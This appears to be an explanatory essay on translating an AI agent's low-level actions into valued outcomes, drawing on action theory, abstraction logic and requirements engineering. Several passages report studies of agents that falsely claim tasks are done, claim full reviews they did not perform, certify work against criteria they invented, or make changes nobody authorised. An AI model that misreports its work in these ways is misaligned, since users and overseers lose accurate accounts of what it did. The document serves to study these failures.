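# Translating an AI Agent's Low-Level Actions into the Outcomes People Value

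## What an agent changes and what people want from it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking steps in other software. In 2026, nearly all agents are built around a large language model. An agent might read a file, query a database or call a function that another program offers, then use the result to choose its next step. Developers call the functions available to an agent its tools. The agent directly changes the contents of computers, such as rows, files, messages and balances. The people who use it usually want those changes only because they tend to bring about something else. For example, a hospital wants the patient to get the right dose, and a shop wants a customer who returned a broken kettle to get their money back.

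Someone has to decide which changes in the computer correspond to which outcomes outside it. A human clerk does this without noticing. If a refund bounces, the clerk understands that the customer still doesn't have the money, whatever the screen shows. An agent has to get the connection from its instructions, its training or checks that engineers put around it, and any of these can give it the wrong connection.

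### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle its refunds, and a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, writes a row in the refund ledger, and calls a payment function with the amount and the account details on file. When the function returns "accepted", the agent sets the row's status field to "completed". The shop and the customer want the right customer to get the money back.

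PYMNTS reported on 1 December 2026, in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), that Amazon's cloud business had added these abilities to its customer-service agents. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, includes a shop in which the agent authenticates the customer, reads the order status, calls the process_return function and tells the customer that the order is now marked "Returned". The graders check the agent's actions, the arguments and sequence of those actions, the reply, the stored state and whether the agent avoided forbidden steps. These are all facts about the software and the conversation.

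The invented agent runs until 1,000 rows have the status "completed". In 30 cases, the customer's account had closed and the payment bounced a few days later. In another 20, the details on file belonged to somebody else, who received the money.

| What happened | Rows | Status field | Bank's final record | Right customer repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money reached the customer | 950 | completed | settled | yes |
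| Payment bounced from a closed account | 30 | completed | returned | no |
| Money reached the wrong person | 20 | completed | settled | no |

By the shop's record the agent succeeded 1,000 times out of 1,000. By the outcome it succeeded 950 times, which is 95%.

Checking the status field cannot identify the other 50 refunds, because the field reads "completed" in all 1,000 rows. A test that uses only this field must give every row the same answer, so it will be wrong about 50 refunds if it passes them all and 950 if it fails them all. Checking a sample of rows has the same problem, and flagging rows at random would flag good and bad refunds at the same rate. In general, a record is enough to determine an outcome only if all cases with the same record have the same outcome.

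The missing evidence has to come from other sources, which differ for the two failures. The bank's return notices identify the 30 bounced payments. Of the 970 rows left, 950 are right, a success rate of 97.9%. The other 20 also look fine to the bank, because the money left, arrived and stayed. To find them, the shop has to learn who holds each account, perhaps by asking customers, which is slow at these failure rates. If the shop phoned 20 customers at random from the original 1,000, it would find on average one who had not been repaid, and a little over a third of the time it would find none.

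Some real agents also produce status fields that never vary. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents on AppWorld, a set of test tasks in simulated apps such as email and payments, where the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani dropped them from the analysis because their field carried no information. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a status.

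### Reports, records and outcomes

In the shop, the record differs from the outcome, and what the agent tells the user can differ from both. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) distinguish the state that the environment records, what the model does and says, and whether the task ends well when they test agents. In one run, a simulated phone customer needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second, and the agent declared the task done although the measured speed was 27.5.

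Advani gives a case closer to refunds, in which an airline agent tells a customer that $686 has been refunded to their card, but the database has no record of it. In the airline and retail tests, such false claims made up 45–48% of all failures, or about one in ten of all runs. The models date from before mid-2026, so the rate may have changed. Advani also checks the agent's message against the database and treats the database as correct, so the rate doesn't cover cases like the shop's, where the database itself is misleading.

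Researchers have a good practical reason for trusting the database, since checking it is fast and involves no human judgement. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated shop and airline in which a run succeeds if the final database is identical to a goal database and the agent's replies contain the required information. They warned that passing might be necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could issue a return that the customer never confirmed. *Counsel* (2026), which reuses the retail tasks, describes the same comparison as a measurement of whether the user's request was fulfilled. That is nearly right inside the simulation, because no bank is involved and no payment can bounce. *DAEDALUS* (2026), a method for giving agents a memory, goes further and instructs a model that grades runs to accept a tool call that returns success as enough evidence that its effect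 happened. When the payment function is connected to a real bank, that inference fails 50 times in 1,000.

The matter is practical in late 2026 because people see less of the work itself. In August, Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans so that an automated check, instead of the user, approves each action by its coding agent, Claude Code. Users had been approving 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that, by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. In October, OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the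 estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

People still intervene in agents' longer tasks. Over the six months before September, OpenAI found at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that the tasks researchers use to measure agents are also better specified than most jobs, with success criteria that a program can check. METR added in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that capabilities had become harder to measure. These figures concern programming and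 research. A refund takes minutes, but a shop that automates refunds does so to stop reading them one by one, and it too ends up with a table of statuses.

### The basic terms

A *low-level action* is a step described in the terms the agent's software uses, such as a call to the payment function or a write to the ledger. What these actions change is the well-defined half of the problem, and people rarely disagree about it. Yao and colleagues represent it as a function that takes the current database and an action and returns the new database and a message to the agent.

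A *valued category* is a kind of outcome that people care about, described in their own terms, such as "the customer has the money back". People usually care about several outcomes at once but mention only one. A shop that asks an agent to refund a customer also wants it to leave other customers' orders alone, but would not think to say so. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found that in 12.8% of the runs that met the stated goal, the agent had also changed something without the user's authorisation.

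A *mapping* connects the two. It is a rule, written M(a, c), that gives the valued categories that hold for low-level actions a in circumstances c. For the shop, M(a, c) contains "repaid" if the call was for the right amount, the account belonged to the buyer and was open, and the bank did not return the money. The three lines of the table above have the same a but different c, so a rule that uses only the agent's steps, or only the status they produce, cannot be the right mapping.

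When an agent maps a request to the wrong action, the action often runs without an error message. In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) gave an agent 236 requests for data analysis. In 153 cases (65%), the query ran but didn't compute what was requested. When asked for accounts with a "sustained negative balance", the agent selected accounts with a balance below zero. When asked for the intersections with the highest fatality rate, it ranked them by total deaths. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the researchers judged the queries by hand, so the 65% figure is a poor guide to current systems. The examples still show how such mistakes replace the condition people meant with one that is easy to compute, as when "completed" is used for "repaid".

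An *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and relations that a person or system uses to describe the world. The software's ontology contains orders, rows, amounts, account numbers and status words, while the customer's contains a bank, a sum of money and a promise from the shop. The customer can say "It went to the wrong person", but the software can't represent this because it stores an account number and nothing about who controls the account.

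A *world model* is what a person or system uses to predict what will happen, stated in its own ontology. The customer's world model predicts that the money will arrive by Friday. The shop's software has a very simple world model, in which nothing happens to a refund after "accepted". The agent's world model may be much richer, because a language model learns from a lot of text about banks, and it may well predict that payments to closed accounts are returned.

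A *latent variable* is a quantity in a world model that the person or system infers and does not directly observe. For example, the agent has no field for whether the customer's account is still open, but it could infer something from a remark about changing banks. Whether the customer has been repaid is also latent, because the agent never sees the customer's bank statement.

A *specification* is an explicit statement of what a system must do, which people can check its behaviour against. The agent satisfies the specification "Set the status to 'completed' only after the payment function returns 'accepted'" in all 1,000 cases. It violates a better one, "Set it only for refunds whose money ends up, and stays, in an account in the buyer's name", in 50 of them. Where nobody supplies a standard, the agent makes one up. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models and the software that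 runs them, describes 35 reports in which agents certified their own work against criteria they had made up. More checking would not have replaced a stated criterion in these cases. In three of them, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed something outside the work it was delivering.

### Three questions about the same failure

Suppose the shop discovers the 50 bad refunds and wants to know what went wrong. The shop might have had the wrong mapping. The agent might have had no internal counterpart to the right mapping, or it might have had one and not acted on it.

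The right mapping depends on people and the world, and people can debate it without considering any agent. For example, they may disagree about whether store credit counts as having the money back, or whether a payment to a joint account does after a divorce. If the shop has defined "accepted" as repaid, an agent that follows this rule perfectly still produces the 95%. A system that learns to score well on such a rule without achieving the rule's purpose is reward hacking, and following the rule more closely does not fix this.

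The agent may represent the mapping internally, with something in its world model that corresponds to "the customer has been repaid" and is separate from "the row reads 'completed'". The 950 good refunds don't show whether it does, because both descriptions are true in all of them. Only cases like the other 50, where only one is true, can distinguish the two. Finding the thing people value inside a system's world model is the problem of ontology identification.

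Some evidence suggests that agents may not always act on what they represent. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted comfortably within each model's context window. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as reviewed. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report misleadingly claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap, although the agent's own log of tool calls showed that the review was incomplete.

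*RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate robots, reports a similar result with images. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of the tasks it failed, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh model shown only the last images the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

Neither experiment shows that the agents represented the failure when they reported success. A model can receive evidence of a failure without recognizing the failure, and from outside this looks the same as recognizing it and reporting success anyway. Telling the two apart requires a way to get a system to report what its world model contains, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The shop can fix part of its problem without solving ELK. If it makes the agent wait for the bank's final notice, the 30 bounced payments will no longer count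 as completed. But the shop still won't know whether the agent can tell a repaid customer from a closed row, and the 20 payments to strangers will still go out.

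## How a low-level step comes to count as a meaningful action

The refund agent takes the same steps whether it repays a customer or pays a stranger, so nobody can tell from the steps alone which it has done. Human movements can be ambiguous in the same way, since someone who raises an arm may be greeting a friend, bidding at an auction or signalling a turn. Philosophers have long argued about how one movement can count as all these actions, and computer scientists have more recently expressed part of the problem in mathematics.

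### One act under several descriptions

The best-known example comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man works the handle of a pump, which fills the tank that supplies a house. Someone has poisoned the water, so by pumping he is also poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe concludes that he performs one action with several true descriptions, some of which form an order: he moves his arm, pumps water, refills the tank and poisons the household. Each later description gives an intention with which he does the things before it.

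Asking "Why?" repeatedly reveals this order. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping because he is refilling the house's supply. Each answer describes the same action but includes more of its surroundings.

A description of an action can also be true without the person acting knowing it. Oedipus intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father with the same blow, so philosophers say that an action is intentional only "under a description". Knowing that a description is true isn't enough to make the action intentional under it either. If the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he was only doing his job, his answer does not make the poisoning intentional on Anscombe's definition, though she then asks whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so.

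In a 1963 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson describes flipping a switch, turning on the light, illuminating the room and, without knowing it, warning a prowler that someone is home. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. His wish for light explains why he turned on the light but not why he warned the prowler, although on his view these are the same action.

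The refund agent likewise calls a function, sends $40, pays the account on file and, in 20 cases, pays a stranger. The approved return explains why it paid the account on file, but not why it paid a stranger. None of this depends on whether software can have intentions. Davidson points out that people often describe events by their outcomes even when no intention is involved, as when a landslide blocks a road. Intentions matter more for blame. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* explains that to hold someone responsible under a description, we must ask whether they knew, or should have known, that the description applied. The shop knew it was paying the accounts on file. Whether it should have known that 20 of them belonged to strangers depends on what it could reasonably have checked.

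### Cause, convention and circumstance

Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) sorts the ways in which a person does one thing by doing another, a relation Goldman calls level generation. Flipping a switch generates turning on the light because it causes the light to go on. Putting an arm out of a car window generates signalling a turn because of a convention. Circumstances can also be enough without a further effect or a convention, as when George has jumped 6 feet and someone else outjumps him by jumping 6 feet 3 inches. Goldman also includes cases where a description adds detail, as when someone who runs also runs fast.

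A successful refund needs a cause, a circumstance and a convention. Calling the payment function causes the bank to move $40. Because the account belongs to the buyer, moving $40 into it counts as paying the buyer. Because the law and the shop's terms treat this payment as settling the shop's debt, it also counts as repaying the buyer. The 30 bounced refunds failed at the causal step, and the 20 misdirected ones failed because the account wasn't the buyer's. The convention can fail too, for example if the shop gives store credit to a customer who has a legal right to cash. Evidence about one of these conditions may not bear on another, so the bank's return notices did not help find the 20 strangers who were paid.

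In *Speech Acts* (1969) and *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle expresses the rules behind the conventional link in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For instance, certain printed pieces of paper count as money in the United States. Searle calls the results, such as payment, debt and ownership, institutional facts because they exist only where people accept the rules that create them. The Y of one rule can be the X of the next. Certain words count as a promise, for example, and a promise in the right setting counts as a contract. Even the "circumstance" that an account belongs to the buyer depends on a rule about what counts as opening an account in someone's name. Anscombe had noticed how much such descriptions presuppose when she contrasted "the stove is burning" with "the man is paying his gas bill".

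Computer records make Searle's formula harder to apply. The philosopher Barry Smith objected that much modern money has no X, because no object in the bank counts as the customer's $40 and the bank's computers only hold records that represent it. Searle accepted this point about electronic money. Engineers face the same distinction whenever an agent writes to a field, because the write may create a fact or only record one. Writing "completed" in a shop's refund ledger doesn't give anyone money. In some countries, however, entering a buyer in the land register makes the buyer the legal owner, so the write comes very close to being the outcome.

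In another of Anscombe's examples, a man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. A refund row contains both kinds of entry. The amount is an instruction, like the shopping list, and the status is a report, like the detective's list, which the agent fills in before the bank has finished.

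### Whether there is one act or several

Anscombe and Davidson hold that the man at the pump performs one act, whereas Goldman holds that he performs several. Goldman's main argument is that "by" relates acts in only one direction. A person turns on the light by flipping the switch, but does not flip the switch by turning on the light. If these were the same act, whatever is true of one should be true of the other. A defender of the single act can reply that "by" explains one description in terms of another, and that explanations often fail when the description changes. In Davidson's example, wanting light explains the act under some descriptions but not others.

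Timing is a harder problem for the view that there is only one act. Suppose someone poisons a victim on Monday and the victim dies on Friday. If the killing is the poisoning, the killing took place on Monday, when the victim was still alive. Davidson raised this puzzle himself, and he later replaced his first solution with another when discussing whether Odysseus killed Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died. Jennifer Hornsby proposes that we talk of a person doing several things in a single action. For example, Mary performs one action, and two of the things she does are flip the switch and turn on the light.

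The dispute doesn't matter for most purposes here, because both sides agree on which descriptions are true of the man at the pump and which facts make them true, and a mapping M(a, c) requires nothing more. They can also agree on when those facts become available. On the day the agent sends $40, the bank has not yet settled or returned the payment, so no mapping can determine for certain that the customer has been repaid. The shop therefore needs either to wait or to use a status that means "not yet known".

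### Two theories and a refinement mapping

Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) define the relation between the two levels precisely in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, which extends a framework from their 2017 paper, *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories*. They describe the same agent twice, once in detail and once in the terms people care about. Each description is an *action theory*, a set of logical statements about which actions exist, when each is possible, what each changes and what is true at the start. Below, L is the low-level theory and H is the high-level theory.

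A *refinement mapping*, m, assigns each high-level action A a low-level program δ that carries it out, written m(A) = δ, and each high-level fact F a low-level formula φ that defines when it holds, written m(F) = φ. In the paper's running example, an agent takes a parcel from a warehouse to a cafe. The high-level action "deliver" maps to unloading the parcel and then getting a signature, and the fact "delivered" maps to "unloaded and signed". One high-level action can have many low-level runs. For example, the program for "take route A" leaves the choice of roads open.

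The refinement mapping m translates high-level terms into low-level ones, and M(a, c) goes in the opposite direction. To get M from m, we take a low-level run and find which high-level actions and facts fit it.

For the shop, suppose the agent can take the steps writeRow(o), pay(o) and mark(o), where o is an order. The step pay(o) sends the price to the account on file, and mark(o) sets the status to "completed". The bank then takes one of two further steps, settle(o) if the account is open and bounce(o) if it is closed. A small refinement mapping could look like this:

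| High-level term | Low-level counterpart |
|---|---|
| refund(o) | BuyersAccount(o)?; writeRow(o); pay(o); mark(o); settle(o) |
| misdirect(o) | not BuyersAccount(o)?; writeRow(o); pay(o); mark(o); settle(o) |
| Repaid(o) | Settled(o) and BuyersAccount(o) |
| Refundable(o) | BuyersAccount(o) and Open(o) and no row yet for o |
| Misaddressed(o) | not BuyersAccount(o) and Open(o) and no row yet for o |

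The question mark indicates a condition that must be true for the program to run, not a step in which the agent looks something up. The shop's software has no field for who controls an account, so L has to describe more of the world than the software does. In M(a, c), the condition belongs to c.

H then needs only a few rules. The action refund(o) is possible exactly when Refundable(o) is true, and it makes Repaid(o) true and Refundable(o) false. The action misdirect(o) is possible exactly when Misaddressed(o) is true, and it makes Misaddressed(o) false and leaves Repaid(o) false.

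### Three runs of the refund agent

For order 17, the agent writes the row, pays into the buyer's account and marks the order "completed", and the bank settles the payment. This is a run of the program for refund(17), and Repaid(17) is true afterwards.

For order 18, the same four steps occur in the same sequence, but the account belongs to a stranger. The condition at the start of the refund program is therefore false, so the steps are a run of misdirect(18) rather than a refund, even though the shop's ledger looks just as it does for order 17.

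For order 19, the agent writes the row, sends the payment, and marks the order, but the payment bounces because the account is closed. No program in the table includes a bounced payment, so the run has no high-level description, even though this is one of the most common ways for a refund to fail.

Banihashemi and colleagues define a function that translates a low-level log into high-level actions. It finds the longest opening part of the log that some sequence of complete high-level actions could have produced. If the log starts with order 19, that part is empty, and the translation is the same as if the agent had done nothing. Any refunds later in the log also go untranslated, because the function can't skip earlier steps. To prevent this, a designer can require that every possible low-level run be at least a partial run of some sequence of high-level actions. For the shop, that means adding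 an action such as "attempt a refund that bounces".

The opposite problem is a log that fits more than one description. If the shop also sends goodwill payments to customers through the same function and steps as refunds, a log could fit both "refund" and "goodwill payment". The paper's conditions for a unique translation include that no two high-level actions share a low-level run. The table's refund and misdirect actions meet this requirement because their opening conditions can't both hold.

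The example assumes that each refund finishes before the next one starts. In a real shop, where payments take days, refunds would overlap, so the log would not be a sequence of complete refunds. One solution is to split refund(o) into sending the money and the money arriving. A later extension of the framework, for agents that don't control the results of their actions, similarly divides each high-level action into what the agent does and how the environment reacts. A designer can then ask whether the agent has a strategy that gets the customer repaid however the bank responds.

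### Acting and translating in either order

A refinement mapping is useful only if reasoning with H gives correct answers about L. For example, two people could follow the agent in different ways. One keeps the full low-level log and translates the final situation into high-level facts. The other translates only the starting situation, then hears the names of the high-level actions and updates the facts using the rules in H. With a good mapping, the two always end up with the same high-level facts.

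In symbols, let T(t) be the set of high-level facts that hold in the low-level situation t, according to m. Let A(T(t)) be the facts that H predicts after the action A. If the program m(A) can run from t to t′, the test requires

T(t′) = A(T(t)).

For order 17, T(t) contains Refundable(17) before the refund and Repaid(17) after it. H predicts exactly this change. H must also allow an action exactly when its program can run to the end.

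The paper states the whole test as a *bisimulation*, a way of pairing high-level situations with low-level ones. (Peter de Blanc has used a numerical relative of this idea to carry goals from one model to another.) When a high-level situation s is paired with a low-level situation t, three things have to be true:

1. Each high-level fact F holds in s exactly when m(F) holds in t.
2. If an action A is possible in s and leads to s′, then m(A) can run from t to some t′ that is paired with s′.
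3. If m(A) can run from t to t′, then A is possible in s and leads to some s′ that is paired with t′.

The two starting situations must also form a pair. Applying these conditions one action at a time proves that the same sequences of high-level actions are possible at both levels and that the same high-level facts hold afterwards.

A theory usually leaves some facts open, so it fits many possible worlds, which logicians call its models. H is a *sound abstraction* of L if every model of L has a bisimulation with some model of H. Soundness makes high-level planning safe because, if H implies that a plan is possible and reaches a goal, L implies that some low-level way of carrying out the plan reaches it too. A planner can also choose the low-level version of each step separately, without revising earlier choices.

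H is a *complete abstraction* if every model of H has a matching model of L. In the delivery example, L specifies that the parcel is an express shipment and therefore a priority, but H doesn't specify its priority. A plan that uses route B, which priority parcels can't take, is therefore possible in H but not in L. This H is sound but not complete. Adding the parcel's priority and the full list of routes to H makes it complete.

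The shop's original assumption could be complete without being sound. Suppose L doesn't specify who holds the accounts or whether they are open, while every order is refundable in H. Each model of H then has a match in L, because L allows a world in which every account is open and belongs to the right buyer. But L also allows worlds in which some accounts are closed or belong to someone else. These worlds, including the one in which the 50 bad refunds were made, have no match in H.

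Soundness can also fail because H has too few categories. Suppose the shop removes the condition about the buyer from refund(o), drops misdirect(o), and calls an order refundable whenever the account is open and no row exists. Orders 17 and 18 then look the same in H before the refund, but only order 17 is repaid, so no general rule stated in H's terms can predict both results. Banihashemi and colleagues cite an older example of how merging categories produces false conclusions. If Japanese cars are reliable and European cars are fast, replacing both terms with "foreign car" lets us infer that a European car is reliable.

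The authors suggest either splitting the high-level action or using more abstract facts that no longer distinguish the results. The shop could split the action by restoring misdirect(o), or it could delete Repaid(o) and keep only "payment sent", which is true of both orders. Both changes fix the mathematics, but the second drops the outcome that the shop and its customers wanted to track.

### Interventions in place of actions

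Research on *causal abstraction* uses a very similar test. A causal model consists of variables and equations that say how some of them determine others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever would normally determine it. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues require that intervening in the detailed model and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it in the simpler model. If τ translates states and ω translates interventions, the condition for an intervention i is

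τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

Beckers and Halpern tightened this in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019) by making the translation of states determine the translation of interventions.

Total cholesterol is a standard example of a measure that combines things with different effects. It includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which was thought to lower it. Raising total cholesterol by 20 therefore has no definite effect on the heart, because the effect depends on which component rises. Similarly, if "refund" includes payments to strangers, the effect of issuing one depends on who receives the money.

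The action theories vary only the steps that the agent or the bank can take, whereas an intervention can change something that neither could change, such as who holds the account for order 17, while leaving the agent's steps the same. Repaid(17) should then become false, but the status should still be "completed". This directly separates two descriptions that are both true in all 950 good refunds.

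Researchers can also intervene inside a system. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues copy internal values from a network's run on one input into its run on another, then check whether the output changes as a high-level model predicts. This tests whether part of the network plays the role of a high-level variable, but a researcher still has to propose the high-level model.

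### What the mathematics takes as given

Suppose the shop writes a worse mapping, in which Repaid(o) means that the status is "completed", and refund(o) means writing the row, paying and marking. In H, refund(o) is possible whenever o has no row, and it makes Repaid(o) true. This mapping passes the test for all 1,000 orders. Acting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then acting, because the agent always sets the status to "completed" and refund(o) always makes Repaid(o) true in H. The abstraction is therefore sound, but it still gives the wrong answer for 50 customers.

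The definition of soundness doesn't connect the word "Repaid" to what customers mean by it, and interventions alone don't solve this. If the shop changes the account holder in L, neither the status nor "Repaid" in H changes. A conflict appears only if someone has already written into H that being repaid depends on who holds the account. The delivery example makes a similar choice by treating "unloaded and signed" as "delivered", so a parcel would count as delivered even if a passer-by signed for it.

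L can also be wrong. If it omits the fact that banks return payments to closed accounts, then it has no bounce(o), and every proof about refunds succeeds without covering returned payments. The framework checks that two descriptions of the agent fit together, but its results depend on both being correct. Incomplete requirements are one reason they may not be.

Later work has automated some of the labour between these two descriptions. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction in the Situation Calculus* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute H from a given L and a given mapping, for a restricted class of cases. *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli, 2026) describes how an engineer can build the abstraction in small steps, proposing new high-level actions with their programs and new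 facts with their formulas, and choosing which details to drop. The method works backwards through each program to find when the action is possible and what it changes, then generates the high-level rules. If a step would make the abstraction unsound, the method rejects it and gives the reason. The paper lists a tool to carry out the method as future work.

Their example is a travel agent that books hotel rooms. Booking a room means selecting it, applying the customer's reward plan if there is one, and paying. The engineer replaces the points balance with a simpler fact, "has a reward benefit", which is true of plan members with at least 100 points. This abstraction is sound as long as points only go up, but it fails if the agent gets an action that spends 100 points. Plan members with 100 and 200 points look the same at the high level, but after spending 100 points, only the one who had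 200 still has the benefit. So giving an agent a new tool can make a mapping unsound even if the mapping hasn't changed.

The method also requires programs to have no loops or open choices. The refund program in the table has neither, but a program that retries a failed payment until it goes through has a loop.

The engineer still has to supply L and m, though language models can help with both. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance used them to propose abstractions in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), and the 2026 paper suggests having a language model propose a mapping that logical methods then check. The check would catch a mapping that doesn't fit L, but not one that fits L and misrepresents what people want.

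Getting L right is also difficult. *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement* (Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) says that obtaining correct action theories from informal descriptions "remains a central challenge". Language models often draft theories with missing preconditions, wrong effects or unnecessary actions. Existing repair methods rely either on human experts or on the informal description being correct. For the shop, that description might be a page of refund policy that doesn't mention closed accounts.

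## The gap as a specification problem

Engineers can use logic to show that two descriptions of a refund agent agree with each other, but customers get their money only if the descriptions also fit the banks, accounts and people involved. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, studies that fit. It starts from the observation that an outcome usually depends on both what the program does and facts outside its control. Engineers can write both down and check whether together they produce what people want.

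### What the machine does and what the world supplies

*Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), an influential paper by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, distinguishes the machine from the environment. The machine is a computer with the software yet to be written, and the environment is the part of the world that matters to the project. For a lift, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors and the passengers. Zave writes that requirements are only about the environment.

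The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces their definitions. A *requirement* states what the customer wants to be true of the environment, *domain knowledge* describes what is true of it whatever the machine does, and a *specification* describes what the machine should do, in terms that a programmer can implement directly. This sense of "specification" is narrower than the usual one because it covers only events and states that the machine shares with its environment, such as the switching of the lift's motor or the signal from a sensor in the shaft.

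If K is the domain knowledge, S the specification and R the requirement, the engineer has to show that

K, S ⊢ R.

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S, without further knowledge of the environment. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift that must stop at a floor. The machine can't observe the car's position, but K includes the facts that a sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor and that the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. S can therefore be "Switch off the motor when the sensor comes on", which stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car travel 12 inches instead, it stops almost 4 inches too high. The machine still satisfies S, but R fails because K is false.

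For the shop, R is that every customer with an approved return gets the money back. S is that the agent sends the price to the account on file and marks the order "completed" when the payment function accepts. To derive R from S, the shop needs the domain knowledge that accepted payments stay paid and that the account on file belongs to the buyer. In all 50 bad refunds, the agent satisfied S but one of these two assumptions was false.

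Sometimes no specification is enough, because the machine can't get the information it needs. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The buttons and sensors of an ordinary lift can't identify who pressed what or who left, so no program could do this unless someone changed the lift first. Likewise, no instructions would have enabled the agent to catch the payments to strangers without a new source of information, such as a bank that compares the buyer's name with the name on the account.

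A refinement mapping also leaves open how a formal term like "Repaid" gets its meaning. Jackson addresses this by requiring engineers to introduce every term with either a *definition*, which builds it out of other terms, or a *designation*, which ties it to something people can observe by giving an informal rule for recognising it. In a warehouse, "expected stock" is defined as all recorded deliveries minus everything issued, while "actual stock" is designated as the number of items on the shelves. Saying that the two are equal is then a claim about the world, which a theft can make false. If the engineers had only the definition, they couldn't state that something was missing.

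"Repaid means that the status is 'completed'" is likewise a definition, so finding an unpaid customer can't refute it. If the shop instead designates "repaid" by the money in the buyer's account, "completed refunds are repaid" becomes a claim that the shop can test. Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a case where a missing designation did serious harm. Before the accident, an indicator showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator registered only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve.

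Designations can't remove all doubt. Jackson lists "payment" among the ordinary words that mean different things to different people, and even to the same person at different times. He asks only that a recognition rule be good enough for the world where the system will operate.

### Wheel signals at Warsaw

Jet aircraft slow down after landing partly by reverse thrust, in which the engines direct air forwards. Reverse thrust in flight would be dangerous, so software keeps it locked until the aircraft has landed. The software has to infer the landing from sensors. In an example of Jackson's that Atlee, Berry and colleagues teach in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (2020), it relies on signals from the wheels:

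- Requirement: reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- Specification: reverse thrust is available exactly when the wheel sensor sends pulses.
- Assumption about the sensor: it sends pulses exactly when the wheels are turning.
- Assumption about the aircraft: it is moving on the runway exactly when the wheels are turning.

The requirement follows from the other three statements by substitution. But on a flooded runway, tyres can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without turning properly. The assumption about the aircraft is then false, and software that fully meets its specification blocks reverse thrust when the pilots need it.

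Atlee and colleagues link the example to Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. One crew member and one passenger died. The real aircraft was more complicated than the example, however. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) lists these conditions for the three braking devices:

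| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Ground spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Wheel brakes, in their main mode | Wheel speed on both main landing gears above 80% of a reference speed |

Wheel speed therefore played no part in releasing the reversers. The software used compressed shock absorbers as its sign of a landing, and this sign failed too. The pilots had been warned of sudden wind changes, so they came in fast, and they banked right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The recorders registered the left one nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. By then the pilots had been requesting full reverse thrust for about five seconds, and they had no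 way to override the lock. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), the engineer Clive Leyman estimates that the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight when the nose wheel touched down, which left 9.3 tonnes on the ground. Each main shock absorber needed 6.3 tonnes to compress, so the two together needed 12.6. Leyman calculates that braking would have started about four seconds late even with the wings level.

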